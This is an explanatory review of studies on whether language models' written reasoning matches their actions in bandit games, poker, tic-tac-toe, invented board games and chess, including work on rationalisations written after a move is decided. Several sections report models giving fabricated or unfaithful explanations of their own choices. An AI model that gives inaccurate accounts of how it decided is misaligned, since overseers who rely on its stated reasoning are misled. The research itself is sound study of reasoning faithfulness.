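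4. They called the action *optimal* if it had the highest true value, *greedy* if it had the highest value among the buttons already tried, and *other* if it was neither. An action that was both optimal and greedy counted as optimal.

The model's reasoning was correct in 89% of cases according to the paper's appendix, or 87% according to its main text. When the reasoning was correct, the model took the optimal action 21% of the time and the greedy one 58% of the time. These two percentages may instead be shares of all decisions, because the row they come from adds up to 87% according to a figure caption. In that case, the model would have taken the optimal action after about 24% of correct calculations and the greedy one after about 67%. On either reading, the model acted on a correct calculation no more than about a quarter of the time.

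The definitions make this result much narrower than it sounds. Once a player has tried every button, the best button among those tried is also the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. A choice therefore counts as greedy only when Gemma passed over an untried button and returned to one it had already tried. Correct reasoning in that situation takes almost no arithmetic, because it only has to give the untried button an infinite value.

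The labels can also be misleading. If green were untried in the example above, the rule would pick green. Pressing blue would then count as "greedy" because blue has the higher UCB value of the other two, while pressing red would count as "other", even though red has the best average and most people would call it the greedy choice.

Another experiment in the paper supports the narrower reading. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27B model try every button at the start, it collected almost as much reward as the UCB rule. The model could choose sensibly among buttons it had tried, but it tended not to try new ones on its own.

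### A contradiction inside the text

Schmied and colleagues print one complete response in which Gemma's choice doesn't match its calculation. Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It computed values of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the untried buttons. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green.

The arithmetic is poor (blue should be about 1.6), but the response counts as correct reasoning because the untried buttons come first. Gemma explained that these buttons were "highly prioritized for exploration", then said green's value was high enough to justify another press.

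In this response, the action matches the model's written conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts the numbers a few lines above it. The infinite values clearly did not determine the choice, though the sentence naming green may well have. A reader who saw only the end of the response would miss the contradiction.

A model that computes that green is best may still press blue in two ways. It may conclude that green is best but press blue anyway, in which case its action contradicts its whole explanation. Or it may reason badly from its calculation, conclude that blue is best and act on that conclusion. Schmied and colleagues compare the numbers with the action without counting the conclusions separately, so their rates combine the two cases.

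### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning and an action, received the reward from the game, and lost 5 points if the response contained no valid action. After training, both versions came closer to the best possible total reward. The share of available buttons that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points, though it still explored too little.

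The gains were larger in tic-tac-toe, where a win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers chose this game because leading models had reportedly struggled to beat an opponent that moves at random. That is a little unfair to the models, as Ruoss and colleagues, who built this version of the game, found that OpenAI's o1 models played it almost perfectly against such an opponent. The results for the 2B model were:

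| Opponent | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | −0.95 | 0.00 |

Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by sampling many possible continuations, and it plays tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. After training, the model went from losing nearly every game against it to drawing. But the prompt listed the legal moves, and without that list the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent, so part of its success depended on being told which squares were free.

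Schmied and colleagues claim in their abstract that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their experiments do not show this directly. They measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model, not in the smaller models they trained. The trained models made better choices, but they could have learned to do so without relying any more on their written calculations. In chess, reinforcement learning has left some models with final moves disconnected from their reasoning.

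The written reasoning did seem to help, however. When trained without it, the 2B model barely matched the untrained model's performance with it.

### Beliefs about hidden information

In the bandit game everything relevant is in the prompt. Card players also have to estimate what they cannot see, which adds another place for things to go wrong. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three kinds of games with hidden information:

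- **Repeated two-player games.** Both players choose A or B at the same time and receive points from a table in the prompt. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds.
- **Generalized Kuhn Poker.** Three players each hold one secret card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card left in the game wins.
- **The Chameleon.** Four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to blend in.

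The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which gave only an action, with no written reasoning. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs about the hidden facts by training linear probes on activations from just before the action, and by separately asking the models about those facts.

Sobotka and colleagues call the first weakness the *observation-belief gap*, the difference between the truth and what a model believes from its observations. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder method than a trained probe. Beliefs were also less accurate when a task required several inferences. In the larger models, the probes identified which of two types of opponent the model faced more than 75% of the time when this took one inference,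 but less than 65% of the time when it took two.

A model's stated belief can be wrong even though its activations contain better information. Comparing the probes with the models' stated beliefs favors the probes, though, because they learned from as many as 2,600 games labelled with the right answer, while the models answered without any such training.

The second weakness is the *belief-action gap*. Suppose that choosing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while choosing B earns 3 and 6. If the model believes that the opponent plays A 70% of the time, its expected scores are:

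A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

B: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9

Playing A is the best response to this belief. A model that plays it only 60% of the time has an expected score of 5.3 points per round, almost a point less than if it always acted on the belief.

In the repeated games, the best response to the probed belief earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of cases. That percentage exaggerates the problem because it includes games in which the model strongly preferred the right action and lost only a fraction of a point. The size of the loss is a better measure. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random choices and the best possible play. Best responses to its probed beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the rest.

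The models may not be failing to act on beliefs, because the "belief" that the probe decoded may be little more than a tally of the opponent's past moves. Sobotka and colleagues found that a simple predictor, given only the visible history and the points table, estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. They also drew the points at random, so in about half of these games one action is better whatever the opponent does. Their sample prompt is such a game. If a model picks the worse action there, no belief about the opponent could explain the mistake. The gap also appears between the models' actions and the beliefs they stated when asked, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe.

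One cause was simply Llama's preference for the label A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise the models' scores.

The researchers also tried to change the model's beliefs directly by adding the probe's direction to the activations. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play towards the intended result in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance. Either the information the probe detects influences the action only weakly, or the model uses a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

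The gap is smaller in a newer model, especially in the simplest games. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, does not expose its activations, so Sobotka and colleagues compared its play with the beliefs it stated. A best response to those beliefs would have improved its expected score in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three. They did not run this comparison on models that reason before answering, but two such models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed little preference for particular letters.

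### Why a mismatch happens

A model's action can differ from its correct calculation for several reasons, most of them mundane. One is a failure of execution, such as a preference for the letter A. Another possible reason is faulty measurement. In Wang's poker simulator, most of the apparent mismatches disappeared once the models had to put their decision on a labelled line. In the bandit experiments, the software pressed a random button whenever it found no valid action in the response, which could also look like a model ignoring its own reasoning.

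Sometimes it is unclear whether the model knew what to do. *VideoGameBench* (2025) describes models playing a Zelda game in which the exit from the first room is at the bottom of the screen. All of them noticed the door, then kept pressing "down" wherever their character stood. *VideoGameBench* calls this a knowing-doing gap. But the models saw only images of the screen, which they often misread, so they may not have known where their character was relative to the door.

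In the grid world that Okcu and colleagues built for gpt-oss-20b, the model sometimes walked into walls. In three cases the researchers examined, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. Like Paglieri and colleagues, they asked for the report separately from the move, so the model may not have considered the wall when it chose.

gpt-oss-20b seems to act more consistently with its decoded beliefs when it reasons first. Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action according to those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when it had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The beliefs did not become more precise, as a probe could locate the agent exactly in 34.8% of cases before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. The loss estimates are rough because they depend on a second model of what gpt-oss-20b values.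 That model predicted only 45.2% of gpt-oss-20b's actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

None of these explanations requires the model to hide its real reasons. A mismatch shows that the stated calculation, read literally, did not produce the action, but it does not show what did.

### Why a match proves less

A model can also act as its calculation implies without having used the calculation, most simply by luck. A model that always answered A would give the best response to its own beliefs in about half of the two-action games, and someone who looked only at those games would find perfect agreement between its calculations and its actions.

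Good play does not require the expected belief either. In one version of the repeated games, the model had to work out the opponent's type from two possible tables of points. The probes did worst in this version, but Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than in easier versions where the prompt listed the opponent's possible strategies. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type. If so, an explanation that named the right type would have matched the action but been wrong about how the model chose it.

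In a cleaner comparison, Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on two sets of examples from a program that follows the UCB rule. One set included the calculation before each action, and the other contained only the actions. Both versions of the model played about as well as the program. The version that wrote out its calculations may have used them, but the other version shows that a model can learn to choose about as well without writing any.

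A match between the stated reasoning and the action can also mislead if the model settled on the action before stating the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b throughout its reasoning and made it choose a direction. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the text committed to a direction. The preference had settled before that point in about 99.9% of them, by a median of 523 tokens. The final sentences agreed with the action but came too late to have decided it. The earlier text may still have influenced the choice, as it did in their transplant experiment.

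A better test would be to plant a mistake in the calculation, as Lanham and colleagues did with other written reasoning. In the three-button example, researchers could change green's value in the model's text from 2.35 to 1.35. The rule would then pick blue, so a model that follows its written values should switch to blue. Researchers would need to repeat the edit with different buttons, because a model that tends to choose blue anyway would pass the first time.

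## Models trained to play and then asked why

Most of the researchers so far tested finished models without knowing how those models had learned to play. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, could have learned both a rook move and the usual reason for it from the same chess website. Researchers who train a model themselves know much more about its training, including whether it ever included reasons for moves.

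*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Emil Ryd, 2026) tests whether a model can describe a rule it has learned. Ryd trained models to act without writing any reasoning, then asked them to explain what they had done. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) tests whether training can make a model's reasoning disagree with its moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model to reason in writing before each chess move, then checked whether the reasoning agreed with the move.

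### Rules that a model has to discover

Ryd published the work on the forum LessWrong. It covers two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned on four tasks in which they had to answer immediately.

The simplest task was to sort four to eight whole numbers between 1 and 100 into increasing order. It served as a control, because a model that can't explain this rule is unlikely to explain anything harder.

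The second task was a lookup in two tables. The first table gives a number for each of several Greek letters, and the second gives a colour for each number. The model sees two letters and has to name the colour listed for the difference between their numbers. If alpha is 9, delta is 4, and the second table lists 5 as green, the answer for alpha and delta is green, because 9 − 4 = 5. The prompt never mentions subtraction, so the model has to discover it from examples.

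Each example comes with new random tables, so memorising that alpha and delta make green doesn't help. To get the colour right, the model needs both numbers and, in some form, the difference between them. Ryd therefore knew in advance what a faithful explanation would have to contain, which nobody knows for a chess move. Ryd concedes that this is still an assumption about what happens inside the model, but it is a fairly safe one.

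The third task was Hot Square Capture, a game made up for the experiment. Two players have one piece each on a board of four rows and four columns. White starts on a1 and Black on d4. A piece moves exactly one square up, down, left or right. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can only capture when moving *from* a hot square. These are the squares marked H:

```
4 | . H . H
3 | H . H .
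2 | . H . H
1 | H . H .
    a b c d
```

Hot Square Capture is an invented game that no book or website had described, so a model could not have recalled its rules. If a model trained only on good moves can state the rule about hot squares, it must have inferred the rule from those moves or guessed it.

Correct reasons in this game are also short. In 48 of the 480 possible positions, the player to move can capture at once. In four others, the player to move is trapped. With White on a1 and Black on b2, for instance, White has to step to a2 or b1, and Black captures either way. In another 16 positions, the player to move can set this trap. The remaining 412, or 86%, are draws with best play.

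The last task was chess. The models received positions from Lichess puzzles in FEN notation and learned to output only the first move of the solution. Ryd tested them on the 100 easiest puzzles to limit the training needed.

### The rules and reasons the models gave

After a model answered, Ryd asked it to justify the answer. For every task except chess, Ryd also asked the model in a separate conversation to state the rules. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies using the real rules.

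Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but explanation grades did not rise in chess or Hot Square Capture, where the models' stated reasons were usually fabricated. One model's output included the claim that a player in Hot Square Capture has to land on an "empty piece", with a hot square between the two pieces. The actual rules let a piece move to any empty neighbouring square, hot or not, and there is no square between two pieces when one can capture the other. The model could have constructed this false rule from the game's name.

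Ryd concludes that the models could not give correct reasons for what they did, with sorting as a partial exception. A correct answer on sorting proves little, because the sorted list was still in the conversation when the model explained it, and increasing order is the first rule anyone would guess. Ryd had the same problem with an earlier version of the lookup task, which used addition. The trained model often stated the rule correctly, but the untrained model guessed it about as often.

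One of the sorting explanations that Ryd gives as an example of unreliability describes a correct rule. The model wrote that it sorted the elements by string length and then alphabetically. For whole numbers from 1 to 100, this always gives increasing order, because numbers with fewer digits are smaller and numbers of equal length sort alphabetically as they do numerically. The model may have compared quantities or text, and its sorted lists would look the same either way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful.

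The chess result is the hardest to interpret because training damaged the models' ability to write about chess, so a model could have good reasons for its moves and still be unable to explain them. Ryd mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to prevent this, but after long training a model would often answer any chess question with a move. Without the ordinary conversations, models completely lost the ability to explain moves. Llama's explanations stayed partly readable but referred to pieces only by their squares, as in the moves it had practised.

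A different weakness of Hot Square Capture is that a model could memorise 480 positions and the right move for each. It would then play perfectly without having learned that hot squares matter, and would have no rule to report. Ryd found that the models did learn narrowly, and often did notably worse when a task changed slightly, for example when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. The lookup task is less vulnerable to memorisation because Ryd tested the models on new tables.

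### Reasoning in writing did not help

The models might have done better if they could have reasoned in writing while they learned. Ryd tried this with reinforcement learning on Hot Square Capture. The models could write whatever they liked before giving a move, and the training rewarded good moves.

Both models learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules or give correct reasons. Their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent or unreadable. This surprised Ryd, who had expected coherent reasoning to develop along with good play. Llama had said before training that it did not know the game, but then began to state false rules. gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules, even in the reasoning before its moves. That is arguably the better answer, because a model that can play but can't state the rules does not know them in the sense being asked about.

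Models can sometimes describe what training has taught them better than this. Ryd cites earlier work in which models could report how much weight they had learned to give to different factors when estimating house prices. One reader of the post suggested that a model reports a learned habit more easily when it fits a familiar kind of person. On this view, a model trained to pick risky lotteries can describe itself as risk-seeking because its training text includes many risk-seeking people, but a habit of subtracting numbers attached to Greek letters is harder to report because very few people in that text do it.

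Another reader objected that the results might not extend beyond two small models that weren't trained to reason. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only about half a year old. That answers the point about reasoning, but both models are still much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on one of those.

### Best moves or best lines

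Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B, on chess alone. Before this training, only 8% of its moves were legal. They first fine-tuned it on engine moves, then used reinforcement learning to improve its written reasoning.

They compared two kinds of engine data. One consists of positions with the single best move, such as `f4g2`. The other consists of positions with a *line*, a sequence of four to six best moves for both sides, ending with the change in the engine's evaluation:

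`e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21]`

Neither the best-move data nor the best-line data contains any explanation. For the main experiment, the team trained one model on each kind, using 60 million tokens of text. Both mixtures also contained smaller amounts of most of the team's other material, which included questions about the board, searches written out in words, and reasoning by a larger model. The team trained a third model on both mixtures, first best moves and then best lines.

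The reinforcement learning used about 16,000 problems of four types. The model had to play a move, choose the best of five moves, choose the worst of five, or list every legal move for one piece. The reward depended only on the answer.

The researchers scored each move by ranking all the legal moves with an engine, giving 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. Random legal moves would average about 0.5. Some serious mistakes lower the score only slightly. In the back-rank position with 20 legal moves, the second-best move would score about 0.95 even though it misses a checkmate.

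After reinforcement learning, the three models compared as follows.

| | Best moves | Best lines | Moves, then lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves when choosing freely | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of the legal moves | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Found the best of five moves | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Found the worst of five moves | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Reasoning score before reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
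| Reasoning score afterwards | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The first two models play about equally well, although the best-move model is clearly ahead when it chooses freely. When choosing freely, all three models beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 0.66. None is a strong player by ordinary standards, and the researchers report that their best model did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3.

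The difference in reasoning is much larger. The scores come from gpt-oss-120b, which read the models' reasoning on 400 positions and rated from 1 to 10 how effective it was, how efficient it was, and how well it matched the final move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call this last rating faithfulness. The table shows the average of the three ratings. Since no rating can be below 1, the best-move model's average of 2.2 means it scored less than 5 for faithfulness.

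In the example Dionisopoulos and colleagues print, the best-move model writes about moving its king to f2. It then writes that the king is safe enough for it to focus on the rooks and that activating them is an option, but it names no rook move. After an empty second block of reasoning, it plays `b2b3`, which it has not mentioned. The judge gave this response 1 out of 10 for faithfulness.

Calling the best-line model faithful is generous, because its average of 5.1 is lower than the 6.3 of the original Qwen model, which could barely play a legal move. The best-line model kept the score it had before reinforcement learning, while the best-move model lost more than half of its score.

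### Fewer false statements

While the best-move model's reasoning was coming apart from its moves, what it wrote about the board became more accurate. The researchers had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, list the moves and pieces mentioned in the reasoning, and then checked the list with chess software. These are the shares of the mentioned moves that were legal:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Afterwards |
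|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 48% | 83% |
| Best lines | 48% | 88% |
| Moves, then lines | 47% | 90% |

The rewards did not depend on what the reasoning said, so this improvement was a by-product of training for better answers. The check is a little strict because it counts a sensible plan for two moves ahead as an error if the second move isn't legal yet, but the researchers found few such cases.

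The best-move model's explanations described the board much more accurately, but they matched its moves less well. Studies that count only false statements can therefore miss a collapse in faithfulness.

The accuracy figure can also rise because a model talks about easier moves. In one small experiment, Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model only to play moves. The share of legal moves in its reasoning rose from 33% to 76%, but the average rank of its moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52. After training, more than half of its moves were pawn pushes at the edge of the board or single steps by a king or rook. Such moves are usually legal and seldom disastrous, so they are an easy way to earn some reward.

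### A model of the board, or a move already decided?

Dionisopoulos and colleagues tentatively explain the difference. A model must track how each move changes the position to continue a line and evaluate the result. If it learns to do this well, its written reasoning can lead it to a good move. The best-move model learned to choose strong moves straight from the board but may have remained weak at reasoning in words. Its text would then be a rationalisation of a move it had "already decided".

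Other evidence makes an early decision plausible. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to show that a model's final answer can often be detected in its internal activations while it is still writing out its reasoning. How often this happens depends on the task's difficulty. Stopping at that point cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. Okcu and colleagues found something similar in their grid world, where the model's preference settled long before a direction was clear from its text.

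Reinforcement learning could easily widen such a split. For each problem, the model wrote eight responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two responses contain the same remarks about rooks. One ends with the rook move the remarks suggest and scores 0.5, while the other ends with the move the model prefers on sight and scores 0.9. Training makes the second response more likely, including the remarks, which had nothing to do with its move. If the model's first impressions are better than its written reasoning, it earns higher rewards by ignoring that reasoning.

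The model trained on both kinds of data had the same practice at choosing moves on sight and became the strongest player of the three, yet its reasoning score fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. Skill at choosing moves on sight is therefore not enough to make the reasoning stop matching the move. This fits the researchers' explanation, since the added lines could have brought the written reasoning up to the level of the first impressions. It also suggests that developers can train a model to play well and give reasoning that matches its play.

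The smaller experiments fit less well. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first tried each kind of data with 15 million tokens of training. The average reasoning scores in five of those runs were:

| Training data | Before reinforcement learning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Best lines | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Searches written out in words | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best moves with other material | 4.7 | 2.4 |
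| Best lines with other material | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The scores fell sharply in all five runs, including both with best lines. In another run, with factual questions about the board, the score fell only from 4.2 to 3.9. The written-out searches are especially hard to reconcile with the explanation, because they spell out moves, replies and evaluations in plain language and so should teach a model how positions change. Small runs may teach too little, but in that case the claim that best lines keep a model's reasoning consistent with its moves depends on the two large runs that included them, both with the same base model.

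There is also no sign that the best-line model knows the board better in general. After reinforcement learning, it answered 64.7% of factual questions about positions correctly, compared with 71.1% for the best-move model, and it was slightly worse at listing legal moves. These tasks mostly test knowledge of the current position, not of how it changes. When asked to give checkmate in 600 unusual positions, the best-line model succeeded more often than the best-move model (8.5% compared with 5.3%), but both were far below gpt-oss-120b (78.3%).

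The lines might instead have taught the model to use its own text. A model trained on best moves writes only one move. In a line, every move after the first has to fit the moves before it, so the model practises using what it has already written. That habit could carry over to written reasoning even if the model learned nothing extra about chess. Training on lines from another game, such as draughts, would give the model the same practice without teaching it how chess positions change.

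The models also trained on different numbers of positions. A single move takes about four tokens and a line of moves takes several times as many, so the best-move data covers far more positions with the same number of tokens. The best-move model's initial judgments may have been better only because it had seen more positions. The results from the model trained on both kinds of data count against this as a full explanation, because that model had seen all those positions and more.

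A direct test would be to ask each trained model for its move without any reasoning. If the best-move model plays as well as before and mostly chooses the same moves, its reasoning contributes very little. If the best-line model plays worse, its reasoning probably contributes to its choice of move. But the best-line model may not play worse. In Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments, the model chose about equally well whether or not its training examples included the calculation.

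### How far to trust the judges

Both experiments use language models to grade explanations. Dionisopoulos and colleagues checked their judge by grading some of the reasoning themselves, without knowing which model had written it. The judge's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with one researcher's and 0.43 with another's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its ratings for effectiveness and efficiency, which make up two-thirds of the average score, agreed less well, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.41. Averaging over 400 positions largely cancels out random errors but does not remove any systematic bias in the judge's ratings.

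An earlier version of the study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* (2025), shows how much the scores can depend on the grading. Both versions include a model trained on what the researchers call guided explanations. A larger model wrote these after being given a position, a move, the engine's continuation and the resulting board, and asked to explain whether the move was good. During reinforcement learning, the trained model's average reasoning score rose from 5.3 to 6.1 in the 2025 version but fell from 4.3 to 2.4 in the 2026 version, although its chess results are identical in the two papers.

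The 2025 version used both guided explanations and best lines as evidence that training on data covering several moves keeps reasoning faithful. The 2026 version makes that claim only for best lines. The comparison between the two main models barely changed, with final scores of 2.2 and 5.3 in 2025 and 2.2 and 5.1 in 2026. The comparison is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the broader claim about data covering several moves is much less so.

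The judge also rated only how well the reasoning matched the move, which is narrower than faithfulness. Its instructions did not cover whether the statements in the reasoning were true. As in the bandit game, a match is weaker evidence about faithfulness than a mismatch. The chess experiment therefore shows that one model's reasoning didn't match its moves, but it doesn't show that the best-line model's reasoning produced its moves.

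In Ryd's experiment, the judge had an easier job because it could compare each answer with the real rules. That makes its correctness grades more believable, but it can't recognise when a model faithfully describes a wrong or unusual method. For example, a model that had memorised Hot Square Capture and said so would have failed.

### Testing a stated rule on another model

Readers of Ryd's post discussed a test that needs no judge. A trained model would write down how to do the task, and an untrained copy would try to follow the instructions. If the copy improves, the instructions contain something useful. As in Parfenova's masking test, leaks are a problem. If the trained model sees the position, it can write the answer into the instructions.

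One reader suggested requiring a single set of instructions for every position, written without seeing any of them. In Hot Square Capture, the instruction "you can capture only from a hot square" would help an untrained model in many positions without giving away a move in any of them. Ryd liked the idea but doubted that it would work with models that can't put their knowledge into words. This method would also reward any rules that work, even ones the trained model does not follow itself.

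Ryd proposes training a model to explain its chess moves, starting with one that has learned the moves without reasoning and explains them badly. Developers would reward it for sensible explanations, with a judge checking every claim against the board. This alone would teach the model to write correct explanations, but Ryd admits it isn't obvious that these would match what happens inside the model. In a second stage, researchers would therefore test whether the model has also become better at describing its own workings on tasks it wasn't trained to explain.

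## Systems built to play well and explain their moves

Ryd's proposed training would start with a model that plays well and explains badly, then improve the explanations. By October 2026, several teams had built chess and Go systems meant to play well and explain their moves. The results give little reason to trust these systems' explanations more than GPT-4.1-mini's just because the systems find good moves. In chess, the strongest of five models came fourth when a judge graded its use of chess ideas. In Go, a model that chose good moves 96% of the time explained them correctly only a little more than half the time.

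### A chess network joined to a language model

The strongest of these systems in chess is QUEEN, which Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton University present in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They built it from two existing models. The first is a neural network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, draw or loss. It plays extremely well even without searching ahead, but produces no text. The second is SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with almost no chess training.

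The team connected the two with extra layers that let the language model use Leela's activations as it writes each word. QUEEN therefore receives the internal numbers from which Leela computes its move, taken from every stage of the network, rather than just the chosen move as text.

At first the language model could not interpret these numbers. The team trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers software can check, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, which pieces can give check, and what the board will look like after up to eight given moves. Afterward, the model located pieces correctly in 99.97% of test questions. It scored 96% on the hardest type of question, which covered captures, checks and legal moves in a future position.

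GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model from OpenAI, then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions. The team kept the 8,602 that recommended a legal and reasonable move. Each explanation contains prose, a best move, the expected continuation, a few other promising moves and an evaluation. A model trained on these examples had a rating of 1782.

The remaining improvement came from seven rounds of training on explanations that the model had helped to produce. Each round worked like this:

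1. The model analyses a position and proposes three moves. If Stockfish considers all three poor, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. Software plays each move on the board, and the model analyses the three resulting positions from the opponent's side.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake or badly misjudges the position, the procedure starts again from that position.
4. Otherwise, a program selects the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one explanation that recommends this move.
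5. The team compares the new line with the model's original one at the first point where they differ. If Stockfish prefers the new line, the explanation goes into the training data.

Suppose the model rates the opponent's prospects after three candidate moves at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns. The program selects the move rated −2.25, and the combined explanation describes why the other two are worse. After training, the model can write such an explanation directly from the original position. Its analyses in the next round therefore contain some look-ahead, and combining them extends it further. The team compares this process to the Bellman update, a standard way of computing a position's value from the values of the positions that can follow it.

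The model's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697.

### The ratings, and what 514 means

These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76%. The team estimated each model's rating from 32 games against eight engine opponents. They used the scale of the Lichess site, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1822.

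By a rough calculation, the margin of error for 32 such games is about 150 points either way. QUEEN's lead over the general models is far larger than that, but the dip after the fifth round and the gap between Gemini and Sol could both be due to chance. None of the games was against a person.

These general models are far stronger than GPT-4.1-mini, which played legal moves only about half the time in Parfenova's puzzles. Newer models may be stronger still. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports general capability index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody appears to have published comparable chess ratings for the newer models.

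The Princeton team trained a version of QUEEN that read a written list of the pieces instead of using Leela, the chess network. This version was rated 514 when tested right after training on explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol, a stage at which the normal version was rated 1782. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) compared the 514 with the finished model's rating and calculated that removing Leela lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points. It is unknown what the version without Leela would have learned from the rest of QUEEN's training.

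The 514 is probably just what the calculation returns for a player who never scores, since another small chess model, C1-4B, got exactly the same figure after losing all 32 games. A version that kept Leela but skipped the training questions also got 514. Tactical puzzles separate the three versions better. The normal version chose a sound first move in 73.9% of them, the one without Leela in 9.7%, and the one without the training questions in 1.3%. QUEEN needs Leela, but it also needs training to make use of Leela's activations.

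According to Novaknown, the Leela network alone has a rating of 2987, so QUEEN loses 290 points relative to the network. The Princeton team calls this loss a form of "verbalization debt". The term comes from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), which compares two versions of a chess-playing language model. One receives a specialised chess program's output as internal numbers, the other as text. The version that received text did worse, and training did not improve its commentary. Some of what a chess network computes may be hard to put into words, which would limit any written explanation of its moves.

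### Three measures of a good explanation

The Princeton team evaluated explanations for accuracy, substantiation and coherence. Accuracy means playing strength. Substantiation means that the line of play supporting the move contains no mistakes, defined as moves that lower the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. For coherence, GPT-5.6-Sol graded the text from 1 to 5 on the moves it discusses, its use of chess ideas such as forks and pins, and its fluency. The table leaves out fluency, on which every model scored above 4.4. The sound-move columns cover 1,000 tactical puzzles.

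| Model | Rating | Sound first move | Sound whole line | Moves discussed (1–5) | Chess ideas (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 43.2% | – | 2.48 | 2.16 |

QUEEN leads in sound lines only because it finds a sound first move more often. When the first move was sound, the rest of QUEEN's line was also sound in about 75% of cases, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. This comparison is a little unfair to QUEEN, because it found the first move in some hard puzzles where the others failed, but QUEEN is still better at choosing a move than at showing what follows from it.

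QUEEN uses chess ideas less well than three general models that play much worse. In one example from the paper, it recommends a reasonable queen move but writes that Black's knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. QUEEN had learned to locate pieces almost perfectly, so misreading the board is an unlikely cause of the error.

The training procedure is a likely cause of the low score. Stockfish checks the moves in each new explanation, but nothing checks the ideas. Qwen is told to add no chess knowledge of its own and not to repair the analyses it combines, so if the model wrongly calls a move a fork, the claim can pass into the next round's training data. The team gives much the same explanation.

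The grades may be biased, since the grader, GPT-5.6-Sol, was also a contestant and gave its own explanations the highest mark for chess ideas. No human player graded any of the text. But favouritism towards its own writing would not explain why Sol ranked Gemini well above QUEEN.

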